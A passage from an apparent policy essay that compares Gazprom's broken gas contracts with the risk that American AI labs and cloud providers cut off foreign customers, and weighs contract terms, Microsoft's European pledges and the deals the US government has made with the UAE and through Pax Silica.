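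OMV won €230 million from Gazprom and deducted it from what it owed for Russian gas, which it was still buying under its Austrian contract (112.ua, *Austrian gas importer wins 230 million euros from 'Gazprom'*). Gazprom stopped supplying OMV within days. OMV had expected this and had already arranged other gas and the pipeline capacity to bring it in.

A company that owes Gazprom less than its award has to find Gazprom property to collect the rest, and Russian courts won't help. *Stress-Testing Arbitration* reports that Russia's Supreme Court began refusing to enforce foreign awards against state companies in 2018, two years before parliament passed the "Lugovoy law", which helps sanctioned Russian companies block foreign proceedings. In March 2024 a St Petersburg court threatened to fine Uniper €14.3 billion if it continued its case. In June 2026, according to Transnational Dispute Management,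 the same court barred NET4GAS from arbitration and set the penalty for disobeying at the amount NET4GAS was claiming.

Gazprom also has few assets that courts could seize in the rest of Europe. Governments there had long been reluctant to let it buy gas infrastructure, and Germany nationalised its main German subsidiary in 2022. Keeping Gazprom out of the pipes and storage sites was sensible for security, as Rehden showed, but it meant that Gazprom had little to lose in a European court if it broke its contracts. In November 2026 Finnish bailiffs were trying to collect €16.4 billion from Gazprom's export company for gas it failed to deliver to Uniper and others. Kommersant's *Yle сообщила о попытках взыскать с РФ и «Газпрома» в Финляндии* (2026) reports the Finnish broadcaster Yle's judgement that most of the money probably can't be recovered, because Finland doesn't have enough Russian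 assets to sell.

Countries further away have their own relations with Moscow to consider. A court in Kazakhstan's financial centre recognised Naftogaz's award in May 2026, but the justice ministry said it would not enforce the award. In July a judge at the same court decided that the court had no jurisdiction, according to The Moscow Times' *Kazakhstan Court Overturns $1.4Bln Naftogaz Arbitration Award Against Gazprom* (2026). Victims' interests can also conflict. Uniper could try to seize other European customers' payments to Gazprom, but Gazprom might then cut off their gas too. Hungary issued a decree in May 2024 to protect its payments to Gazprom from such seizures.

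Gazprom paid large awards before the war. In December 2019 it paid Naftogaz $2.9 billion over an earlier transit contract, and the Polish repayment followed in 2020. Naftogaz had been pursuing Gazprom's assets across Europe, and Gazprom needed a new transit agreement because the old one was about to expire. After 2022 the tribunals still worked in much the same way, but Gazprom's reasons for obeying them had mostly disappeared.

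Uniper's right to terminate may be worth more than its damages. Before it had that right, Gazprom could stop delivering without releasing Uniper from the contracts. If deliveries had resumed, Uniper would have had to take the gas or pay for it into the 2030s. The contracts covered about 25.6 billion cubic metres a year, more than a third of Europe's long-term take-or-pay obligations to Gazprom. Stern and colleagues argue that the possible return of cheap Russian gas also discouraged rival suppliers. A partner that loses AI access would want the same right to terminate quickly, especially if it had promised not to buy from anyone else.

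### Unequal dependence or higher stakes

One explanation for the failure is that the two sides never depended on each other equally. Europe could not replace Russian gas in one winter. Russia earned about $55 billion from pipeline gas in 2021, but more than three times as much from oil. At first, withholding gas didn't cost Russia much. When Nord Stream was running at 40% of its earlier flow, a price two and a half times higher would have kept Russia's revenue from the pipeline unchanged. Average monthly prices in 2022 ranged from €80 to €235.

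Over the longer term, Russia depended on the gas trade more than Europe did. Its West Siberian fields had no pipeline to China, and in 2023 Gazprom reported its first annual loss in more than twenty years. Europe, meanwhile, found other sources of gas. Russia's threat was therefore strongest for about a year and weakened each time a customer opened a new import terminal.

Transit through Ukraine fits this explanation well. Russian gas kept crossing the country for almost three years of full-scale war. Either country could have stopped the flow, but both earned money from it and had reasons not to antagonise the customers. It ended when the contract expired and Ukraine refused to renew it.

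But unequal dependence can't explain why Russia cut off gas in 2022 and not earlier. Germany was already heavily dependent on Russian gas in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea, and Gazprom went on to sell record volumes to Europe in 2018. By 2022, the Kremlin had more to gain from weakening European support for Ukraine. Gazprom bore most of the commercial loss but had little say in the decision. The choice of which countries to cut off also suggests a political motive, since Germany had accepted the rouble payment mechanism and still lost its gas, while Hungary, whose government opposed much of the EU's policy on Russia, kept receiving it.

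Commercial considerations still seem to have mattered, though, because Russia reduced supplies in steps and kept selling where the sales did not harm its war effort. If politics had outweighed every commercial consideration, it would presumably have cut everyone off at once. Russia probably broke its contracts because the stakes were higher, and it could have expected the pressure to work because Europe depended on its gas in the short term.

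Russia also had less future business to lose. In March 2022 the European Commission proposed cutting Russian gas imports by two-thirds within a year, and EU leaders agreed to phase them out. In the worked model, a supplier facing a partner that could leave would lose future profits worth 40.5 by breaking its promise. If the partner was going to leave in five years anyway, those profits would be worth only 16.6, which is less than the crisis gain of 20. Announcing a departure before being able to leave can therefore make a cutoff more likely, though not certain. Poland told Gazprom in 2019 that it would not renew its contract, and Gazprom kept supplying gas until the dispute over roubles.

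### Customers with another source

Lithuania bought all its gas from Russia until it leased a floating import terminal, the *Independence*. Gazprom cut its price by about a fifth in May 2014, several months before the terminal arrived. This is the clearest case of a fallback getting the buyer a better price before it was used. Lithuania stopped importing Russian gas in April 2022.

Poland had prepared too. When Gazprom cut off supplies in April 2022, Poland's gas storage was about three-quarters full and its contract with Gazprom had eight months left. It had an import terminal on the Baltic, and a pipeline bringing Norwegian gas was due to open that autumn. Bulgaria, which had relied on Russia for nearly all its gas, was still waiting for a new pipeline from Greece and had to arrange liquefied gas at short notice.

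Germany had no import terminal when Russia invaded Ukraine. It hired a floating one, sped up the permits, and opened it in December 2022, less than ten months after the invasion. It also required companies to fill their gas storage, and paid for much of the gas when prices were near their peak. Storage was almost full by November. German storage holds about a quarter of a year's consumption, so it gave Germany time to find other suppliers but could not replace them. Europeans also used nearly a fifth less gas than usual that winter, partly because the weather was mild and factories cut production.

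Uniper's own costs fell quickly once it could plan ahead. It secured later replacement gas on better terms and saved €2.3 billion in 2023. Its new contracts are much smaller than the ones it lost. Uniper (2026) lists two with a Romanian producer for 14 terawatt-hours over up to five years, and others with three companies for about 96 terawatt-hours of liquefied gas. Together they total roughly 10 billion cubic metres over their whole terms, less than half of what Gazprom had owed Uniper every year.

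The new supply has its own risks. By 2024 nearly half of the EU's liquefied gas came from the United States. Buyers of liquefied gas can switch sellers without building a new pipeline, but sellers can also divert shipments to whoever pays more.

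## What a company can promise: Microsoft's European commitments and the labs' own terms

An American technology company could cite an American order as its excuse for cutting off customers, as Gazprom cited a Russian decree in its dispute with Gasum. By spring 2025, Trump's tariffs and his pause in intelligence sharing with Ukraine had made that risk seem real to Europeans. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said officials in Washington weren't talking about shutting down European data centres, but he called the possibility a "real concern" for his customers, according to an AP report carried by Fortune.

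On 30 April Microsoft published "digital commitments" to Europe. It promised to fight any shutdown order in court, arrange for European companies to take over its services, and keep a copy of its code in Switzerland. These promises cover its cloud, meaning the computing power, storage and software that customers use in its data centres. AI models are only one part of that, but Microsoft is in much the same position as an AI lab because it has customers abroad and a home government that can give it orders.

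### A promise to sue

If any government orders Microsoft to "suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe", the company must contest the order by every legal route, including a lawsuit. It does not have to keep the service running, so it could sue, lose and switch everything off without breaking this commitment.

The clause still has some value. A company with defence contracts or an antitrust problem might prefer to settle quietly with its own government, and a contractual duty to sue makes that harder. But a European customer could see only whether Microsoft had sued, not how hard it was arguing in private. Microsoft also announced no compensation for customers who lost service. It had gone further on privacy, promising to compensate customers if it disclosed their data in violation of EU law. In the worked model's terms, Microsoft would forfeit no hostage if it stopped serving Europe and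 would lose only future business.

Microsoft points to its record of suing the American government. In its best-known case, it refused to comply with an American warrant for e-mails stored in Ireland, and an appeals court ruled in its favor in 2016. In March 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering the case, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which required American providers to produce data wherever they kept it, and the court dismissed the case as moot. Microsoft counts this as a success because the Act confirmed its right to object when a demand conflicts with foreign law. But Congress had changed the law under which Microsoft won its appeal, much as it had changed the law governing fuel for India's Tarapur reactors.

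The e-mail case lasted more than four years, which helped the customer because the e-mails stayed in Ireland in the meantime. A similar delay would hurt a customer whose service had stopped, unless a judge paused the order immediately. The June 2026 ban on Anthropic's models ended before any judge ruled on it. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an analyst firm that follows Microsoft, added that the company's promise holds only if the American government obeys its own courts. Smith did not address what would happen if the government disobeyed them.

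### Who has the clause

Microsoft said it would put the clause in its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. By November 2025 it had added the clause to "all relevant government contracts", without explaining which contracts are relevant. The original list omits private companies, cities, universities and international organisations. These groups would benefit if Microsoft defeated an order covering the whole continent, but they couldn't make Microsoft sue.

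Microsoft has given Britain a looser assurance. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told MPs in February 2026 that the company would defend its government customers in American courts "all the way to the extreme end", according to the transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026). He relied more on commercial logic, saying that technology is one of America's greatest exports and that there was little argument for cutting off an ally. The committee's chairman replied that the Americans had been threatening to invade Greenland.

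flyingpenguin's *The Empty Promise Microsoft Made to EU Customers*, a post on a personal blog, argues that the pledge protects against the wrong danger. No government has ever ordered a large cloud company to shut down across Europe, but governments do impose sanctions on individual customers. The wording allows this reading, since an order to drop one customer doesn't obviously suspend "cloud operations in Europe".

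The blog is less convincing when it argues that sanctions would override the clause. The American order against the International Criminal Court, printed by govinfo, applies "notwithstanding any contract entered into" before it. That would defeat a promise to keep serving a sanctioned customer, but Microsoft promised only to go to court, which the order wouldn't prevent.

### European partners and a copy of the code

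Under Microsoft's back-up plan, European partners would keep its services running if a court required the company to suspend them. But an order from the Commerce Department is not a court order, and it can take effect the same evening. Read literally, the plan might require the partners to wait until Microsoft had lost a lawsuit challenging the order.

The plan is furthest along in France and Germany. Bleu, a joint venture of the French companies Capgemini and Orange, offers Microsoft's cloud services under French control. Delos, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP, is building a similar service for German public bodies, with German staff and data centres. Microsoft promised only to "pursue arrangements" for its ordinary European data centres.

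The partners would also get legal rights to use the back-up copy of Microsoft's code kept in Switzerland. This resembles software escrow, which business customers have used for decades. Suppose a hospital depends on a scheduling program from a small software firm. The firm gives a neutral agent the program's source code, the version that programmers can read and change, and instructions for turning it into a working program. The firm should deposit a new copy with each release, because an old one may not match the version the hospital is running.

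The agent then verifies the deposit. In a basic check, it confirms that the files open and match a list. A thorough check involves building the program on a clean machine and running it, which is the only good way to discover that the firm left out a password or a component it buys from someone else.

To obtain the code, the hospital tells the agent that a release condition has occurred, usually that the firm has gone bankrupt or stopped maintaining the program. The firm typically has a week or two to object. If it does, an arbitrator or a court decides. After a release, the hospital may use the code to maintain its own copy, but not to sell it. Escrow is most useful after a bankruptcy because a firm that no longer exists is unlikely to object, while one that is still trading can dispute whether it has stopped maintaining the program.

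Microsoft has published little about how any of these steps would work in Switzerland. Its November 2025 list of steps already taken did not include the code copy, and Microsoft (2026) still told Swiss customers in February that it "will store" the copies. It has not named an agent or described a test build. Some governments can read its source code at special centres, including one in Ireland, but that does not prove anyone else could build and run it. American export controls can also apply to American technology abroad, so a new order might forbid the partners to use code already in Switzerland.

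The hospital could hire two programmers and keep its scheduling program going for years, but a cloud needs data centres, thousands of engineers and constant security repairs. Microsoft says it analyses more than 84 trillion security signals a day, and a partner holding only the code would not get that analysis. NL Times reports that a Dutch critic named Baauw said the copy was of no use to him as a customer.

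He is right about ordinary customers. A company like Delos could do more with the code, since it would already have buildings and trained staff. Microsoft's own data centres are also in Europe and, as the company points out, can't be moved. A government could take them over, as Germany took over Gazprom's subsidiary, and partners with the code might keep them running for a while. The partners would still lack many of the AI models, because Microsoft's cloud offers thousands of AI services from hundreds of providers, and Microsoft can't deposit another company's model weights without permission.

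### The prosecutor's e-mail

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In May AP reported that Microsoft had cancelled his e-mail address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (carried by PBS as *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*). Other businesses and charities had cut back their work for the court because they feared becoming targets.

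Microsoft (2025) replied that it had been in touch with the court since February "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never suspended its services to the court as a whole. The reply leaves open who disconnected Khan. In June Smith repeated the denial and declined to explain what had happened. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* cites a German report that the company's lawyers had found a way to avoid a repeat. According to that report, they now considered Microsoft merely a technical platform, so customers would decide which of their employees could use it.

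Milward went further in February 2026, telling the MPs that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to end Khan's access. One MP objected that Khan had no reason to stop using his own account and that Microsoft had to follow the sanctions. "We did," Milward answered, and added that the court could switch its own users on and off. Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy in the evidence and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*. Microsoft's corrected account again described a process that had led to the disconnection.

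Bert Hubert, a Dutch software expert, was a little unfair to Microsoft when he told a newspaper that it had promised this would never happen, "and now it happens anyway". The talks with the court began more than two months before the pledge, so the disconnection may have come first. Microsoft had also never promised to protect anyone in Khan's position. The court is neither a national government nor the European Commission, and nobody had ordered Microsoft to stop its European operations.

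The episode is better evidence of the pledge's limited scope than of dishonesty by Microsoft. Milward told the MPs that a company that "willingly" cut off its customers would not be in business for long. He is probably right, but a sanctions order makes the company's willingness irrelevant. The lawyers' new theory might protect the next individual Washington sanctions, if his employer is brave enough to keep his account open, but it would not help if Washington sanctioned the employer.

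### Nayara Energy

The next known cutoff came after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, on 18 July 2025. Microsoft suspended its services, and Nayara's employees lost Outlook and Teams, which they used for e-mail and meetings. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff* reports that the refiner turned to Rediff, an Indian provider, for temporary e-mail.

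Nayara complained that it had also lost access to its own data, despite having paid for its licences in full (The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025)). Microsoft tells customers that they can export their data at any time, but that doesn't help a customer who is already locked out. A partner that relies on a hosted AI model could lose access in the same way to whatever it keeps on the lab's servers, such as the records of its automated agents.

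Nayara sued Microsoft in Delhi and blamed its "unilateral interpretation" of the European sanctions, according to WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025). On 28 July the court issued notice to Microsoft. Two days later Microsoft said it had restored the service and was discussing continuity with the European Union (Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025)). Nayara then withdrew its petition (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*).

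The timing suggests that the lawsuit helped, though the court never ruled on whether the suspension was lawful. Nayara could sue Microsoft's Indian subsidiary in an Indian court, and Microsoft had a large Indian market to protect. Khan had neither advantage. If Microsoft had misread the sanctions, as Nayara claimed, it could restore service without disobeying anyone. It would have much less freedom to do so under an explicit order from Washington.

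The Nayara case also shows that a customer may have to worry about more than one foreign government. Microsoft has since put its European data centres under a board of European nationals, which may reassure the German government but would not have reassured Nayara, an Indian company under European sanctions.

### From promises to offline machines

Microsoft's later changes rely less on legal promises and more on equipment that customers control. In February 2026 it began offering a version of its cloud that runs in a customer's own building with no connection to Microsoft (Microsoft (2026)). In October it announced that tools for running AI models on site would follow in November, and that customers could keep the master key to their data on their own hardware. It also said that European partners would oversee its engineers' remote access to customers' systems (Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft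 adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud*).

Nobody can switch off a disconnected machine from Washington, so the customer gets a dependable service, but without frontier models. The machine gets no updates while it is disconnected, and Milward described the arrangement as suitable for certain types of work "over a period of time". The models Microsoft advertised for these systems in 2025 included Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT OSS, all of which anyone can download.

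Some governments still hesitate to buy from Microsoft. In July 2026 Ireland postponed a Microsoft contract worth about €1 billion during a debate about the country's dependence on American suppliers, according to ServerNews' *Ирландия приостановила тендер с Microsoft на €1 млрд* (2026). The risk of losing sales like this one is probably Microsoft's strongest reason to keep improving its offer.

### The labs' standard terms

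AI labs promise their ordinary business customers much less. Anthropic's June 2025 commercial terms allowed it to end a contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately if it believed the law prohibited the service. OpenAI's business terms allowed it to suspend a customer if the law required this, or to prevent a security risk or a credible risk of harm or liability. Neither lab promised to challenge a government order. Large customers negotiate their own contracts, which are mostly secret and may protect them better.

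Google's cloud terms promise more notice. Google commits to warning customers twelve months before it discontinues a service, unless it offers a materially similar one instead. It can discontinue a service sooner to comply with the law, address a security risk or avoid a substantial economic burden. The exception for similar services is important in AI because a lab can present each new model as a replacement for the last.

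Individual models don't last long. Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring one. OpenAI gave developers three months' warning before withdrawing the preview version of GPT-4.5 in July 2025, less than five months after its release. The day it launched GPT-5 that August, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying users after complaints. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This means a retired model could be revived, but it gives customers no right to use it.

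A partner that wants frontier access will usually be glad to exchange an old model for a better one. Its main problem is that the standard terms don't entitle it to the better one. A lab could keep every existing service running, sell its next model only to Americans, and still comply with those terms.

The three companies also limit most of their liability to roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. In the worked model, the captive partner pays 2.5 a year and would lose 5.5 a year from a cutoff, so it could recover less than six months of its loss. A hostage of 2.5 is also far below the 15.5 needed to make the supplier keep its promise in a crisis.

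Agreements between governments and companies have not filled the gap. Britain signed non-binding memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. The American and British governments agreed a "technology prosperity deal" that September, but it was suspended by the following February, as the committee's chairman noted when questioning Milward. Milward said Microsoft's British investments would continue anyway. The head of Britain's quantum industry association told the same hearing that there had been "no deal as such", only a list of things to do.

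### When the lab itself decides

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by businesses based in China or other countries where it doesn't offer its products. It had long refused customers located in China, and the new rule also covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, such as in Singapore. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with intelligence services, and that they could use its models to help China's military or to train competing models through distillation.

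No government had ordered Anthropic to adopt this rule. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that it would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Anthropic's willingness to lose that revenue weakens the argument that commercial interest will keep a lab serving its customers. The rule also depends on who owns the customer, so a European firm could lose its access by selling a majority stake to a Chinese buyer.

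Commercial rivalry can have the same effect. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic withdrew most of the capacity it sold directly to Windsurf. Windsurf's chief executive said he had received less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd for the company to sell its models to OpenAI. The purchase fell through, another company bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access. OpenAI gave Cursor notice in 2026 for similar reasons.

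To limit such decisions, a partner can negotiate a contract that bars the lab from terminating at will, fixes the eligibility rules for the whole term, and requires the lab to deposit money that it forfeits if it leaves. A lab would resist giving up its right to cut off dangerous users, but the contract could limit that right to cases of misuse that an independent expert confirms.

| Risk | What a contract can do | What it leaves |
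|---|---|---|
| Higher prices | Tie the price to what American customers pay | Increases that affect everyone |
| Reduced capacity | Reserve a measured amount of computing, with automatic refunds | A lab that would rather pay the refunds in a shortage |
| Early retirement | Set a minimum life for each model and a right to its successor | Disputes over which model is the successor |
| The lab drops the customer | Narrow the grounds for termination and require a deposit | A lab willing to forfeit the deposit |
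| Bankruptcy | Place the software in escrow | The need for chips and skilled staff |
| Sanctions or an export ban | Require a lawsuit, return of data and a refund | Loss of service from the first day |

A lab could also offer to compensate customers if its government orders a cutoff, which would give it a stronger reason to lobby against one. But a ban on foreigners would hit all its foreign customers at once, and their combined claims could exceed what the lab could pay. Uniper lost more than €13 billion because of a single gas supplier. A promise to compensate one hospital or one small country is believable, but a promise covering all of Europe is less so because paying the claims might bankrupt the lab.

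It would be cheaper to let the partner quickly exit its own side of the bargain, an option Uniper lacked for two years. If access stopped for, say, thirty days for any reason, the partner would be free to buy from the lab's rivals and restart whatever programme it had suspended. The partner would not have to wait for a tribunal, because this right would not depend on the lab having done anything wrong.

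## Trading data centres and supply-chain cooperation for access

A right to leave quickly is worth more to a partner that provides something the lab would not want to lose. Governments in the Gulf, Asia and Europe now offer American companies sites, electricity, investment and help with supply chains, and expect AI in return. The main arrangements are the data-centre agreement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates, the American AI Exports Program, and Pax Silica. What the governments have published about them includes no firm promise to keep supplying frontier models.

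### The campus in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025 President Trump and the Emirati president unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. The plan reserves the computing power for American hyperscalers (companies with very large clouds, such as Microsoft) and other approved cloud providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42, the Emirates' leading AI company, builds the campus, but American companies operate the data centres. EnterpriseAM, a business newsletter, reports that G42 is building Stargate UAE, the first large project there, for OpenAI and Oracle to run.

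The Emirates also pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and may buy up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. The pledge comes to $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the country's annual output, so the Emirates may never invest the full sum. The deal ties chip shipments to matching Emirati investments, according to The Decoder's *USA approves billion-dollar Nvidia AI chip exports*. This lets each side slow down if the other does, as Ukraine's exchange of warheads for fuel did.

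But each exchange leaves the Emirates more exposed than the United States. The Emirati money ends up in the United States, where the government could freeze it, as Western governments froze Russia's reserves. The chips go to Abu Dhabi, but American companies run most of them.

None of the chips in the first licences went to G42. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN to buy up to 35,000 chips each, according to *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026). At roughly two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, G42's full allotment would use about 70 megawatts, or 1.4% of the planned campus's power capacity.

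The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, the official summary of the agreement, commits the United States to "facilitate deeper technology cooperation" but gives no quantity of chips, minimum term or grounds for suspension. The agreement itself may be more specific.

In July 2026 the United States moved the Emirates into a group of countries with easier export rules. The Commerce Department doesn't enforce its licence requirement for advanced AI chips for most of that group, but it kept doing so for the Emirates, with exceptions for government agencies and companies on an approved list. According to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), two Emirati AI companies are on the list, but they must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. The department decides applications case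 by case. It made the rule without public consultation.

Being on the list also doesn't override restrictions based on who will use an item and for what. One of the powers Lutnick cited in his June letter to Anthropic imposes this kind of restriction, for military-intelligence users. A listed company could therefore still receive a similar letter about its chips. The list also doesn't guarantee anyone access to hosted models.

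In the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, the Emirati ambassador says his country is "all in" on American technology and "not hedging." That was not quite true, since Emirati developers were also building on Alibaba's Qwen. It is also an odd thing for a buyer to tell its seller, because it can weaken the buyer's bargaining position.

### Packages for export

The American AI Exports Program promotes packages that combine chips, data services, models, security and applications. Groups of companies assemble the packages, and American officials present them to foreign buyers. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications by July 2026, according to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), an analysis by the Berlin think tank GPPi. The Chinese news service 财联社 reports in *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026) that the department chose the first 33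 in November and invited companies to apply, from the end of that month, for support with particular foreign deals.

The program's benefits go to the sellers. A chosen group of companies may get help from American diplomats, faster review of its export licences and referrals to government lenders. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) states that even these companies have no guarantee of a licence, financing or official support, so their foreign customers have little reason to expect a firmer promise.

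In return, the customer pays for a mostly American package. Normally at least 51% of the hardware's value must be American, American owners must control any closed model, and the package may not include a Chinese open model. The customer can still use Chinese models, but has to arrange that separately.

One exception could protect a partner's fallback. The Commerce Department can let a foreign "national champion" supply the models or most of the hardware in packages for its own country. GPPi gives the example of Mistral providing the model in a package for France. If the American companies then withdrew, France would still have a developer with paying customers. But Mistral could not supply the model in packages for Germany or Japan, which would limit its growth, and American officials decide whether to allow the exception.

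Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the program should serve American foreign policy instead of approving deals that companies would make anyway. That could make a buyer's access more secure, because the government would lose more by breaking a deal its diplomacy depends on, but it could also give the government more reason to use the deal as leverage in an unrelated dispute.

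### What Pax Silica's members signed

Pax Silica calls for cooperation on supply chains, investment screening and the protection of sensitive technology. The *Pax Silica Declaration* lists frontier models among the areas for partnership, and its signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The text does not define "trusted partner" or explain how a country could lose that status, and it has no clause on continued supply.

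Even so, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers the wording a reversal of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip exports to most countries. The new policy starts from access instead of limits. But a promise to try is hard to break, since a supplier can nearly always claim to have tried.

The European Commission announced on 25 June 2026 that it had signed the Pax Silica declaration for the European Union. Anthropic's two best models had been offline for almost two weeks by then. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) mentions stronger supply chains and new opportunities for European business, but not access to models. Mythos 5 came back on 26 June, but only for approved American organisations.

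Europe gave up little by signing, because the declaration binds neither side, but it missed a chance to ask for something while Washington wanted its signature. Members would give up considerably more under the draft letter, which would bar them from competing initiatives, and the American commitments would be no firmer.

Singapore's experience in November 2026 shows how little protection membership gives. On 15 November it was one of ten governments to sign a further declaration in San Francisco, which proposed five working groups on subjects such as AI adoption and technology security (Bureaucracy Times, *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). In a release dated the same day, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau announced a new rule on remote access to AI chips (BIS, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports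 that the rule also requires new licences for advanced chip sales to Singapore and four other countries. Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sold there would end up elsewhere. Companies with sales under way got 90 days to obtain a licence.

The Commerce Department may have been right about the risk, and it may grant most of the licences. But the State Department runs Pax Silica, and the partners' signatures on it did not restrain the Commerce Department.

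In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan as members of Pax Silica, and finds few tangible results so far. He supports the initiative, but warns that it will suffer if partners don't see clear benefits.

| | US–UAE agreement | AI Exports Program | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the partner gives | A site, power, construction, investment in America | Payment for a mostly American package | Cooperation on supply chains and technology protection |
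| What America offers | Chip licences and American-run data centres | Promotion and faster licensing for the sellers | Joint projects and an effort to provide access |
| Published promise of continued supply | None in the official summary | None, and no guarantee of a licence | To "endeavor" |
| What America can withdraw | Licences, approved status, hosted models | Official support, licences, hosted models | Joint projects, chip licences, hosted models |

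### Compute for access

Leicht thinks partners should ask for more. Under his compute-for-access proposal, a country builds data centres quickly and offers the capacity to American labs, which are short of it. In return, the country asks the labs for access on par with the American market, and counts on them to lobby Washington against a cutoff.

Lobbying of this kind can work. Nvidia campaigned publicly against the Diffusion Rule, and the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, though Trump had his own reasons to drop his predecessor's rule. But Nvidia's interest in foreign sales did not prevent the new licence requirements of November 2026.

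In the worked model, a breach causes losses of 4.5 a year. A government that counts only 1 of that 4.5 will break the promise for any gain above 9. If lobbying made it count 2, it would keep the promise for gains of up to 18, but it would still break it in a crisis that raised the gain to 20.

How hard a lab lobbies also depends on who paid for the data centre. If the host pays for everything and the lab rents space, the lab loses little by leaving, so a host should want the lab to invest its own money in the data centre, even if this slows construction. Abu Dhabi chose faster construction, and G42 is building the data centre.

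The demand for equal treatment also needs careful wording. Mythos 5 was never on the open market, so a promise covering "every model sold in the United States" might not include it. The contract should also cover restricted releases, for example by giving the partner's hospitals and banks the same route to approval as American ones. If the government chose who was approved, the lab could not make this promise on its own.

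### Could the host keep the chips running?

If access stopped anyway, the host country would still have a data centre full of American chips. It could pass a law to requisition them, and its courts would probably uphold the law, although it might have to compensate the owner.

American law would still apply to the chips. The export rules for the Emirates also cover transfers within the country, so handing the chips to a local company not on the approved list would require an American licence. Emirati government agencies can currently receive such chips without one, but Washington would presumably end that exemption as soon as an agency seized any. The host would risk losing future chips, spare parts and software support, and local companies that helped could face American penalties.

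The host would be in a better physical position. It controls the electricity and cooling, and a builder such as G42 knows the site. Nvidia has denied that its chips contain a kill switch. The American operator would hold the passwords and the software that coordinates thousands of machines, but competent engineers could wipe the machines and install other software. Repairs would be harder. If 5% of the chips failed every year and the host could not replace them, 77% would still work after five years, but newer chips would by then far outperform them.

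If the host seized a data centre, it would probably still lose the frontier model, because the departing lab could delete the weights or leave them encrypted. The host would then have to run an open model or one of its own. Seizure therefore gives the host a better fallback but does not restore its access to the frontier model.

That fallback could be formidable for a campus the size of Abu Dhabi's. Five gigawatts could power about 2.5 million chips at two kilowatts each, and Leicht guesses that a frontier project would need about 3 million. This is one good reason for Washington to insist on American operators and to release the chips gradually.

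A host could avoid having to seize chips by owning some from the start and leasing them to the lab. If the lab broke its promise, the lease would end, and the host would already have its export licence, its own passwords and staff who had run the machines. G42's 35,000 chips are the closest thing on the campus to this arrangement. In a cutoff, a small allocation under local control may be more useful to the host than a much larger one under an American operator.

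### Published grounds for withdrawal

A more ambitious deal would limit when the American government may intervene. In *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, Chavez (2026) observed in February that Washington had offered no guarantee of uninterrupted access to America's most advanced AI. American companies had themselves raised the risk of withdrawal when the Commerce Department asked for advice on the Exports Program. Chavez suggests clearer terms for suspending access, and practical rights to leave and to move work elsewhere.

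An allied-access framework could set general rules for such trades. The United States would publish the security standards a country must meet and the events that justify suspending access, such as proven diversion of chips to China. It would have to give notice and evidence, and suspend only the customers or models involved. A country that met the standards would keep its access without renegotiating for each new model.

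The text would have to prevent Washington from adding new grounds later. Britain's nuclear fuel assurance does not rule out such additions. Oil companies address the same worry with stabilisation clauses, in which a government promises to exempt them from certain later laws or compensate them for the cost. An access framework could likewise fix the grounds at signing and require compensation if Washington added to them.

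A framework made by regulation might not last long; the Diffusion Rule survived for four months. A treaty or an act of Congress would be harder to undo, though not impossible, as Tarapur showed. Publishing the grounds for withdrawing access would still make a breach easier to identify. Washington had made its allies hardly any promises, so in June 2026 nobody could say whether it had broken them.

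In 2025 Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, proposed a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips.

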